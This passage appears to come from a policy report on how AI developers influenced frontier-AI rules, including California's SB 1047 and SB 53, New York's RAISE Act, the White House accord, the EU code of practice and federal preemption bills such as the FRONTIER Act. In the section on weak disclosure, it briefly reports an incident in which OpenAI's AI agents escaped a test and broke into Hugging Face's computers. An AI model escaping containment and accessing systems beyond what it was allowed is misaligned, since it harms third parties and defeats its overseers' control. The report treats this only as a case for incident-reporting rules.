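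OpenAI's requests to Congress included "pre-deployment evaluation gates", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. The phrase could mean that a developer must finish certain tests and then decide for itself whether to release, or that a regulator must first be satisfied with the results, which would be a licence. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) reports that OpenAI's statement did not name a federal bill, so there was no bill text to show which meaning was intended. OpenAI separately backed the independent audits in the FRONTIER Act, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

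Critics close to the White House accused AI companies of seeking rules that would protect their dominance and raise costs for smaller competitors. OpenAI's stated position doesn't fit that accusation well. OpenAI said it wanted the duties to fall on the few companies building the most powerful models, and to spare start-ups, small developers and open models. It also wanted the rules to depend on a model's capabilities, not the company's size. These two aims would conflict if a small company built a very capable model. A draft that covered that company would support the critics' accusation, while one that exempted it would be evidence against it.

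Twenty days later, on 29 September, Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check the controls, work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee this work. The signatories wrote that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). They added that turning the steps into law might make sense as the technology develops.

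Under the accord, the companies will meet to set standards themselves. It does not create a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. On 3 December, administration officials and the six companies agreed on dates, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies are to hire auditors and form internal teams by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to hold the first board committee meetings by that date as well.

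| | Draft of May 2026 | Order of 2 June | Accord of 29 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines the model | Federal agencies | Federal agencies | The company, then an outside auditor or evaluator |
| Time set aside before release | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | None |
| Who decides which models are covered | The NSA, by a classified benchmark | The NSA, by a classified benchmark | The accord refers to "frontier models" and sets no threshold |
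| Government power to stop release | None | None | None |
| Position in early December 2026 | Replaced by the June order | In force, with a framework finished in August | In force as a promise, with auditors due by 31 December |

The accord did not repeal the June order, and developers can take part in both, but the accord gives companies more control. Meta and xAI, whose leaders reportedly lobbied in May against review by federal agencies, signed the accord, under which they work with an auditor and help write the standards. Zuckerberg called it "a significant positive step". The companies' change of position makes sense if they had objected mainly to the government's role in testing.

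It's less clear how much the companies shaped the accord. They signed it, and the promise that they will set the standards is plainly in their interest. But without dated drafts or records of the negotiations, outsiders can't tell whether the companies removed stricter terms or Trump never asked for any.

### Can private auditors replace a licence?

Dean Ball, co-author of the paper on entity-based regulation and a former White House AI adviser, has made the most developed case for relying on private bodies. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposes that government authorise and oversee private organisations that certify developers. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that their customers cause by misusing their models.

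Ball's plan addresses some weaknesses of licensing. Private organisations can pay for technical staff whom agencies struggle to hire, and they can change their standards without waiting for Congress. They also partly shield developers from politicians who may want to punish them. This last argument grew stronger in 2026, when the administration vetting Anthropic's models was also fighting the company in court. Ball still wants government involved, though. With Kevin Frazier, he called for a period in which officials could test models before release. Frazier and Rozenshtein quote Ball describing case-by-case access through back channels as "opaque and essentially lawless".

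The main objection is that an optional scheme lets the company decide whether to join. Suppose certification costs a developer $10 million, including delays. If the developer expects lawsuits over misuse to cost it $30 million a year, it has good reason to join. If courts rarely hold developers responsible and the expected cost is only $3 million, it will stay out. The plan therefore depends on strong liability rules, which developers also lobby against. Certifiers might also compete for clients by being lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. Ball relies on government oversight to prevent this, so officials would still need enough expertise to recognise a bad certifier.

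The White House accord is weaker than Ball's plan on each of these points. It gives government no authority over the auditors, and it offers companies no legal protection that they would lose by breaking their promise. California's SB 813 of September 2026 is somewhat closer to Ball's plan because it has a state agency set criteria for independent evaluators, but it doesn't require developers to hire them.

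Frazier and Rozenshtein argue that opponents of an orderly vetting process are making a hasty, indiscriminate one more likely after a serious cyberattack. Their warning is reasonable, but they assume that a voluntary process would have reassured politicians enough to prevent an overreaction. The auditors hired under the accord could provide an early test of that assumption. If one of them reports that a company's controls don't work and the company releases its model anyway, nothing in the accord allows the government to stop the release.

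## How has industry changed reporting and audit rules?

Like the White House accord, a reporting rule lets a company decide when to release a model, but the state can fine a company that breaks the rule. California offers the best evidence of how industry has changed such rules, because the same senator wrote two different bills and the same governor acted on both. State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 combined reporting with liability, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Wiener's next bill on the subject, SB 53, imposed no new liability, and Newsom signed it a year later.

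### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. Before training, a developer had to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down. Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

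This ban resembled a licence, except that no official had to approve anything. The developer judged the risk itself, and the attorney general could challenge its judgement in court, before or after any harm. The state could sue for damages and, if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, could also seek a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, rising to 30 per cent for later violations. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum penalty would be $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

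Courts deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered how good its safety plan was, how faithfully it had followed the plan, and how the plan compared with those of similar developers. This comparison would have given each developer a reason to keep up with its more careful competitors. The bill would also have required cloud companies to identify any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model.

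### The letters of 2024

On 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it did not support the bill but would if legislators made all the changes it proposed. The bill then included a new regulator, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called a Division of Frontier Models, and let the state seek large penalties even if no harm had occurred. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so officials might enforce the wrong ones. It wanted every large developer to publish a safety plan, but said "the state should not prescribe or enforce what is in it". It also wanted developers to share liability for a catastrophe if their poor plan had contributed to it, even if somebody else had misused the model.

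The committee amended the bill three weeks later. Wiener said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024), and the final text supports this. Legislators removed the new division, though they gave some of its powers to a board and an existing agency. They limited the largest penalties to cases involving harm or an imminent threat. Courts would consider the quality of a developer's plan, as Anthropic had asked. Legislators also deleted section 22605, on uniform pricing for computing power, which Anthropic had called irrelevant to safety.

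The amendments are unusually good evidence of a developer's influence, because they came soon after Anthropic's dated requests and the bill's author, Wiener, acknowledged the connection. They do not show that Anthropic caused every change. In Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law*, Wiener says they addressed the concerns of Anthropic "and many others in the industry".

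Legislators refused several of Anthropic's other requests. They kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, although Anthropic wanted 15 days, as well as whistleblower protection for contractors and the checks on cloud customers. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) described the bill as about halfway between the original and its own proposal. It said the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that it was not certain, and it did not ask him to sign.

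On the same day, OpenAI (2024) sent Wiener a letter opposing the bill. It argued that frontier models affect national security, which is a federal matter, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. It also repeated a warning from Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, that companies might incorporate elsewhere or withhold models from the state. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That is nearly right, though OpenAI did object to state bodies enforcing the safety plans. It identified no fault in the plans themselves, the audits or the duty of care. Wiener could meet some of Anthropic's objections by amending the bill, but he could do little about OpenAI's without abandoning it.

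Other companies objected to the bill's substance. Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, criticised it for "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and for placing unrealistic obligations on open-source providers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Google registered as opposed unless the legislature amended the bill. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that it would hinder innovation and investment. Elon Musk, who owned xAI, endorsed the bill.

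Start-ups feared that companies such as Meta would limit their liability by no longer giving their models away. Wiener promised to address this concern, partly by narrowing the shutdown duty, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. The final bill required developers to be able to shut down only the models they controlled, not copies that other people had downloaded and were running themselves.

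The amendments won over few opponents. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Newsom to veto the bill, objecting to its liability provisions, shutdown duty and checks on cloud customers. It said "there was no fixing" the bill, however many times legislators had amended it. The San Francisco Public Press reported that 165 companies and organisations registered their opposition.

### Newsom's reasons for the veto

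Newsom (2024) rejected OpenAI's main argument. In his veto message, he disagreed with people who said that California had no role in regulating the technology's national security implications, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted". He objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to large systems even when people used them for basic tasks.

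The focus on large models does not by itself explain Newsom's veto, because he later signed SB 53, which has the same computing threshold and reserves most of its duties for large developers. After the veto, he appointed an expert working group, which cautioned against thresholds based on a company's size because a small company could build a dangerous model. Trade associations quoted this warning when they objected to SB 53 (California Legislature, 2025), but Newsom still signed it. The threshold may have troubled him less because SB 53's duties were lighter, or it may never have been his main reason for the veto.

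Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* concludes that Newsom "buckled under industry pressure". This is plausible, but prominent California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, also opposed the bill. Lobbying may have partly caused their opposition. No public record shows what Newsom would have done without either group.

### What had gone by the time Newsom signed SB 53

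The table compares the final texts of the two bills. Its last column lists objections that companies and business groups made in 2024, some of them to an earlier draft.

| Clause | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 | Who had objected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | A duty of reasonable care, with damages for breaking it | No new liability for harm | California Chamber of Commerce |
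| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut down training and the models they control | None | California Chamber of Commerce |
| Audits | Every year from January 2026 | None | Anthropic, over unclear standards |
| Safety plans | Must describe protections that would meet the duty of care; the attorney general can read the full text | The company chooses its precautions and must follow its plan; no state right to read redacted parts | Anthropic and Meta, over state standards |
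| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including events that only raise the risk of critical harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger; mostly for events that cause harm | Anthropic, over the deadline |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and some unpaid advisers | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Anthropic, over contractors |
| Maximum penalty | 10 per cent of training cost, then 30 per cent, if there is harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation, with or without harm | Anthropic, over penalties without harm |

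SB 53 looks much more like Anthropic's 2024 proposal than SB 1047 did. It adopts the 15-day deadline, leaves out contractors and lets companies choose their own precautions. But it drops liability, which Anthropic had wanted to keep in a narrower form. In its letter to Newsom, Anthropic warned that with transparency alone, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face only public disapproval, and it recommended harder incentives, such as stronger liability for catastrophes. A year later, Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and praised its disclosure requirements as an improvement on the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the earlier bill. SB 53 fines large companies for breaking their own plans, but a company can avoid the fine by promising very little.

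Liability was already missing from SB 53 before the final negotiations. Wiener based the bill on the working group's report, which Transformer says contained no serious discussion of legal liability. If industry helped bring about the veto, it also helped set the starting point for SB 53. This influence may have been the most important, but comparing only the drafts of SB 53 would miss it.

Legislators then weakened the bill further. In early September 2025 they removed the audit duty, raised the revenue threshold and lowered the maximum penalty. The legislature's list includes ten other changes. One removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Another kept companies' assessments of the models they use internally out of public reports, so the state receives only confidential summaries. A third took away the attorney general's power to change the definition of a covered developer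 and left the Department of Technology to recommend changes instead.

A less noticeable edit narrowed the rule on reporting stolen models. The July version would have required companies to report unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, if that access could lead to safety risks. The final law requires a report only if the access results in death or injury. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told the San Francisco Public Press that someone who fully controlled a stolen model could train away its safeguards. A report made only after someone has been hurt may come too late to help.

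It is mostly unknown who asked for these edits. Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, told the San Francisco Public Press that the discussions involved the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. He said Anthropic had provided technical assistance and Wiener had talked to TechNet, a trade association. When the newspaper asked who was behind individual edits, Wiener's staff said they were "unable to answer these questions". Anthropic had asked legislators in 2024 to leave out contractors, but that doesn't prove it did so again in 2025.

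The source of the higher revenue threshold is even harder to trace. The legislature's list of amendments doesn't identify who asked for it. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association complained in their joint letter that the bill exempted smaller developers of dangerous models. They may have wanted a different kind of threshold, or somebody else may have asked for the increase.

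The three associations also asked that companies get at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty, and that they be allowed to withhold trade secrets without justifying each redaction. The final law includes neither provision. The associations also called a $1 million fine excessive for a paperwork error. SB 53 is arguably stricter here than SB 1047, whose large penalties applied only where there was harm or an imminent threat. But the penalty clause in the text AGORA reproduces covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that conceals an incident breaks the law without facing a fine under that clause.

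OpenAI asked for a broader exemption. In August 2025, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, urged Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had done both, so it could have met the state's requirements without doing anything new. The final law's provision is much narrower. California can accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule instead of its own, but only if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent, and it can't accept compliance with the EU code.

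### What else had changed by 2025

In the second year, Newsom also had a report from experts he had chosen himself, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047. Signing a bill based on that report was politically easier than signing one that members of his own party in Congress had told him to veto.

Compliance had also become cheaper. Sixteen companies had promised in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and most large developers had done so by the time SB 53 reached Newsom. In its letter of support, Anthropic described the bill's requirements as practices that it and many competitors already followed. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to support the bill, since a legal duty would stop competitors from saving money by disclosing less.

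The federal alternative to a state law had become weaker. In October 2023, President Joe Biden had issued an executive order that required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to tell the Commerce Department about their training runs, their protection of model weights and the results of their safety tests. OpenAI's 2024 letter cited this order as one reason to leave frontier models to the federal government. Five months after the letter, on 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked the order. The Republican platform had promised the repeal, and investors who disliked the order had supported his campaign, but that doesn't show that they caused it. After the repeal, a California reporting law would no longer duplicate federal requirements.

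Because of these changes, comparing the two bills can't isolate the effect of dropping liability. SB 53 might have failed in 2024 even without liability, and SB 1047 might have had a better chance a year later. Still, the opposition was much quieter in 2025, and dropping liability was probably part of the reason. Transformer reports that companies raised their complaints mostly in Wiener's office, and that they talked about paperwork, trade secrets and inconsistent state laws.

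### New York's governor rewrites a bill

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. It applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for training. Their safety plans had to detail protections that would appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm. They could not release a model if their own tests showed that it posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Penalties could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, the same as SB 1047's penalties for a model that cost $100 million to train.

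Companies had several chances to influence the RAISE Act. Its author, Assembly Member Alex Bores, gave the leading developers an early draft in 2024 and another before he introduced the bill. According to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, Bores said that some groups engaged with the bill's substance, while venture capital groups in California offered no serious edits and later paid for a campaign to kill it. An industry super PAC opposed Bores when he later ran for Congress.

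The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, opposed the bill. It signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and spent over $100,000 on digital advertising against RAISE and other New York bills. Some of its Facebook advertisements came with a form letter to Governor Kathy Hochul, who could negotiate changes to the bill after the legislature passed it.

Hochul signed the act in December 2025 in return for amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. The amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90 per cent, to $1 million and $3 million, and removed the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. The main duties now apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so a laboratory with no products would be exempt even if it spent heavily on training. But New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and added an oversight office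 in its Department of Financial Services. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

SB 53 gave Hochul a text that a large state had already adopted. In his signing statement, Newsom had called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Companies that had weakened the California bill could therefore benefit again in New York, because matching California's law meant weaker rules. It isn't clear how much Hochul was responding to these companies. She may have thought that two similar laws would be easier to enforce and to defend against federal preemption.

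### The return of audits

The yearly audit in Illinois's SB 315 is the clearest exception to this pattern. It starts in January 2028, two years before the audits that California removed from SB 53 would have started. Illinois's legislature kept the audit requirement in the law it enacted, so opposition from some companies is not enough to block one.

One explanation is that developers' positions had shifted. By September 2026, OpenAI was supporting mandatory audits in a federal bill, and later that month six companies promised in the White House accord to work with outside auditors or evaluators. A developer that expects to pay for an audit anyway has less reason to fight a state over it. The delay until 2028 also weakens the objection that there aren't enough qualified auditors. But without the companies' letters and the successive drafts of SB 315, it is hard to tell whether developers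 accepted the audit, helped design it, or opposed it and lost.

California took a more cautious approach in 2026. SB 813's scheme of independent evaluators is voluntary for developers. Its companion law, AB 1405, regulates AI auditors, not the developers they examine. OpenAI and Anthropic backed both laws.

Their support makes sense because most of the new obligations fall on the evaluators, and a favourable assessment is worth more to a developer if the evaluator has met a public standard. The laws might still make stricter regulation more likely. If California gains enough qualified evaluators, opponents of compulsory audits will no longer be able to argue that nobody can carry them out.

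### The European code of practice

In the EU, the main duties became law before companies began to negotiate the details. Under the AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure their models. A code of practice explains how to do this, and companies may either sign it or show in some other way that they comply.

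The European Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts to write the code. They published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and the final version in July 2025. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part in the consultation, and the companies that build the models also had separate workshops with the drafters.

Some of the changes between drafts favoured developers. Early drafts listed large-scale discrimination among the risks that every signatory with a covered model had to assess. The third draft moved it to a list of further risks for companies to consider. The final code requires outside evaluation of the riskiest models, but a company can skip this if its model is as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. The published drafts show what changed but not whose comments led to each change. The US government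 was also objecting to the code in the spring of 2025, so not every concession can be attributed to companies.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. xAI signed the chapter on safety and security but not those on transparency and copyright, so it was apparently more willing to make commitments on catastrophic risk than on documentation or copyright.

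Signatories must give the AI Office detailed safety documents, but they don't have to publish them in full. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener contrasts this with SB 53, under which disclosures are less detailed but public. The EU regulator gets more information, but California's system also lets researchers, journalists and competitors check what a company has promised.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties against companies whether or not they signed the code. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million, whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation. For models that were on the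 market before August 2025, providers have until August 2027 to comply.

By influencing the code, developers could make compliance easier but could not reduce the fines, which were set in the act. In California and New York, each state's bill contained both the duties and the penalties, and companies could seek changes to both until the governor signed it.

### Did industry accept weak rules or weaken them?

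Industry has come to accept some reporting and audit rules, but weakening the bills won little of its support. After amendments weakened SB 1047 in August 2024, most of its opponents still wanted a veto. After amendments weakened SB 53 in September 2025, the three trade associations still opposed it unless Wiener made further changes, and Anthropic was the only large developer to support it publicly before the vote.

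The amendments to SB 53 may have been meant to satisfy Governor Newsom rather than legislators. Wiener probably didn't need to remove the audits to get a majority, since the Assembly passed the bill 57 to 7 and the Senate 29 to 8, and the same legislature had passed the much stricter SB 1047 a year earlier. But he needed Newsom's signature, and the governor's office took part in the talks that preceded the final amendments. In New York too, legislators passed a strict bill, and most of the known concessions came when the governor negotiated. Companies that want to weaken a reporting bill may therefore do best to focus on lobbying the governor, who can block it alone and may worry more than most legislators about investment in the state.

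Anthropic's requests weakened SB 1047 in several respects. Its endorsement of SB 53 may have helped that bill become law by showing that a developer found it acceptable. But Newsom had good reasons to sign a bill based on his own experts' report, so the endorsement may have made no difference.

The outcomes of the reporting bills mostly matched the typologies' predictions. Developers changed the deadlines, definitions and penalties but did not defeat the duty to report. The removal of liability and of California's audit duty suggests that companies have more success against requirements that could cost them a great deal or let outsiders check their claims.

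### Weak disclosure as a first step

Woodside defends SB 53's transparency requirements as "evidence-generating policy". He argues that legislators don't yet know which harms AI will cause, so they should first require companies to disclose what they know, then use that information to design later rules. The law includes some steps toward this. By January 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. Starting that month, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies.

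Even without a new law, disclosure could also lead courts to impose some of the liability that legislators left out. If most developers publish plans that include a particular test, an injured person could cite those plans as evidence of what a reasonably careful company does. Transformer makes this argument about SB 53. Developers might respond by promising less in their plans.

The argument is weaker where the law doesn't collect the information needed for a stricter rule. Suppose a company's AI agents escape from a test and break into another firm's computers, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, and nobody is injured. SB 1047 would have required the company to report this within 72 hours if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, but SB 53 may not require a report. If most near misses go unreported, the state's yearly summary could make the technology look safer than it is,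 and companies could cite that summary as evidence against further regulation.

Illinois has already gone further than California, but California's incident summaries can't be the reason, because none had been published yet. Illinois legislators may have learned from the published safety plans or just reacted to news about AI. The first real test of the argument will come in 2027. In August 2024, Anthropic told Newsom that more prescriptive rules could make sense in "as little as 2-3 years", once best practices were better established. Two years have now passed, so legislators could ask Anthropic which of its practices are ready to become requirements for everyone.

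## How has industry fared in the fight over which government may regulate?

A single sentence in a federal law could stop California from enforcing its deadline for developers to report safety incidents, and technology companies have lobbied Congress for this kind of preemption. Preemption counts as constituent policy in Lowi's scheme because it determines which government may impose duties on developers, rather than imposing any itself. President Trump has pursued it through orders, letters and lawsuits, but by early December 2026 Congress had not passed a law to preempt state AI rules.

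### Three ways to displace a state law

Suppose a state requires developers to report safety incidents within 24 hours, and Congress then passes a rule that allows 72. Under full preemption, the state can no longer enforce its deadline, and developers have 72 hours everywhere. If Congress displaces state rules without writing its own, developers have no deadline.

Under a moratorium, the state can't enforce its law for a fixed period, say three years. The developer gets the same relief until the period ends, and can use that time to persuade Congress to extend the moratorium. Legislators in other states also have little reason to write rules that nobody can enforce until 2030.

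Floor preemption keeps the state's 24-hour deadline because it is stricter than the federal 72-hour one. It overrides only weaker state rules, such as a 15-day deadline. A developer still has to meet the 24-hour deadline in the strict state, and now has to meet the 72-hour deadline in states that had none.

### A ban with nothing in return

Republicans first tried the broadest version, a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. In 2025 they put it into a budget bill, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Hung (2026) points out that the ban covered even state laws that didn't conflict with any federal rule, and provided no federal oversight to replace them. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas championed the ban, according to FedScoop's *White House gives Congress its AI policy wishlist in new legislative framework*. Another Republican, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, forced a vote on it,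 and the Senate removed it by 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025.

The margin probably overstates the opposition. Republican leaders revived the idea within months, so some senators may have voted against the ban only because it had already lost. Even so, Lowi's theory predicts that legislators will divide by party over constituent policy, and on this vote they hardly did.

On 18 November, Trump called for a single federal standard, and the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said Republicans might add a ban to the annual defence bill, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025). That attempt failed too. By March 2026, House leaders and the White House hoped to attach preemption to a package of children's online safety bills, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*.

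Blackburn, who had removed the moratorium, was willing to limit the states if developers faced federal duties. In March 2026 she introduced a bill that would displace some state AI laws and let people sue developers over defective design or a failure to warn. Law firms disagree about how far its preemption clause goes. Reed Smith's *Federal AI activity and the growing tension over state preemption* describes it as a federal floor, while National Law Review's *The Politics of AI Regulation* (2026) says it would preempt state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

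### What the president could do alone

An executive order can't repeal a state law, but it can make the law expensive to keep. Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. States whose AI rules the administration considered "onerous" would also lose some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

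Governors of both parties objected. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) quotes Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, as saying "an executive order can't block states". California's Gavin Newsom accused Trump of trying to enrich himself and his associates.

The agencies were slow to carry out the order. The Justice Department set up its task force in January 2026, but in May the Commerce Department's list of onerous laws and related steps at two other agencies were still stalled, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. On 1 July, the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement that would treat a law like Colorado's AI Act as preempted wherever it conflicts with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that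 the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

The order also required a proposal for Congress, which the White House published on 20 March. This framework recommends that states not regulate AI development or penalise developers when others use their models unlawfully. States would keep their zoning powers, general laws on fraud and consumer protection, and control over their own use of AI. The proposal would therefore remove state reporting rules and much liability under state law, but counties could still refuse data centres. Just Security likewise identifies reporting duties and liability for catastrophic harm as the White House's main targets.

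### Utah, Colorado and Connecticut

The administration had more success pressuring individual states. Utah's HB 286, by the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, resembled California's SB 53, with the same computing and revenue thresholds and 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. It passed a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026, the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

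The letter is a plausible cause, since Utah's senators belonged to the president's party and had his staff's objection in writing. But that account contains no evidence that a company asked for the letter. Fiefia later unseated a state senator in a primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote, and plans to bring the bill back.

The AI developer xAI, Elon Musk's company, openly challenged Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which dealt with algorithmic discrimination, in which automated systems treat some groups unfairly. Both xAI and the Justice Department sued. Colorado rewrote the act before any court ruled, and Governor Jared Polis signed the new version on 14 May 2026. It relies mainly on notice, and EPIC said it removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

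The lawsuits probably added to the pressure, because a state has to pay to defend a law that it may lose anyway. But they weren't the only reason for the rewrite, since Colorado had also postponed the original act until June 2026, which suggests that its legislators had their own doubts. The federal government's participation makes it even harder to estimate what xAI would have achieved alone.

In Connecticut, a trade group without such help failed to stop a state AI bill. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) opposed SB 5 at a hearing in March 2026. On 1 May, legislators from both parties passed the bill, which sets safeguards for AI in employment, consumer systems and platforms for young people, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026). CCIA asked for a veto six days later, warning of a "fragmented regulatory environment".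 Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, signed the bill anyway, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports.

Three states are too few to settle the matter, and the Connecticut and Colorado laws cover far more than frontier developers. Still, the two bills that industry or the White House stopped or softened were the ones the federal government had attacked directly.

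Technology companies welcomed the December order, and CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, praised the March framework the day it appeared. As with the AI Action Plan, their agreement with the White House doesn't prove that they influenced it. Trump could sign an order without the approval of Congress, whose members answer to voters in the states that wrote the laws. But a later president can revoke that order, as Trump revoked Biden's, so companies that want lasting relief need a statute.

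### Audits and incident reports as the price

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that would have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build models. In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months. The federal duties would also have lapsed after three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

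The two sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Each attempt after the moratorium either displaced fewer state rules or required more of developers, and some did both.

| Proposal | State rules it would displace | Time limit | What developers would owe in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, removed July 2025 | Rules on AI models, AI systems and automated decisions | Ten years | Almost nothing |
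| Discussion draft, June 2026 | Rules specifically on developing models | Three years | Safety plans, incident reports and six-monthly audits |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developers' duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | None | Three tiers of duties |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Only state laws less protective than the bill | Full text unpublished | The July duties, with wider incident reporting and new rules on AI that helps to build AI |

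The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets duties in three tiers based on developer size. All three tiers cover companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and each tier adds to the one before.

| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over the past 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | A public report on each new model; incident reports within 72 hours, or 24 if people are in imminent danger |
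| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent | A published safety framework, a yearly independent audit, registration and regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent | A government-licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months on whether the safeguards are adequate |

The federal bill is stricter in several respects than the state laws it would replace. California's reporting rule mostly applies once a model has caused harm, but three of the bill's four triggers don't require harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in, because loss of control of a model is one of those triggers. Fines could reach $1 million a day for each violation, so one lasting 30 days could cost $30 million.

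The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days at first and then for renewable periods of 90 days. Unlike a licence, this leaves a developer free to release a model unless the government acts. It would also protect developers, because federal officials could restrict a model on those grounds only through this procedure, with written reasons and a right to a hearing. Anthropic was guaranteed neither written reasons nor a hearing when the government used export controls to stop the spread of Fable.

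Under another clause, which favours developers less obviously, officials could raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending but not lower them. They could therefore release a company from its duties as training became cheaper, but not extend the act to a smaller model that turned out to be dangerous.

### What states would lose under the July bill

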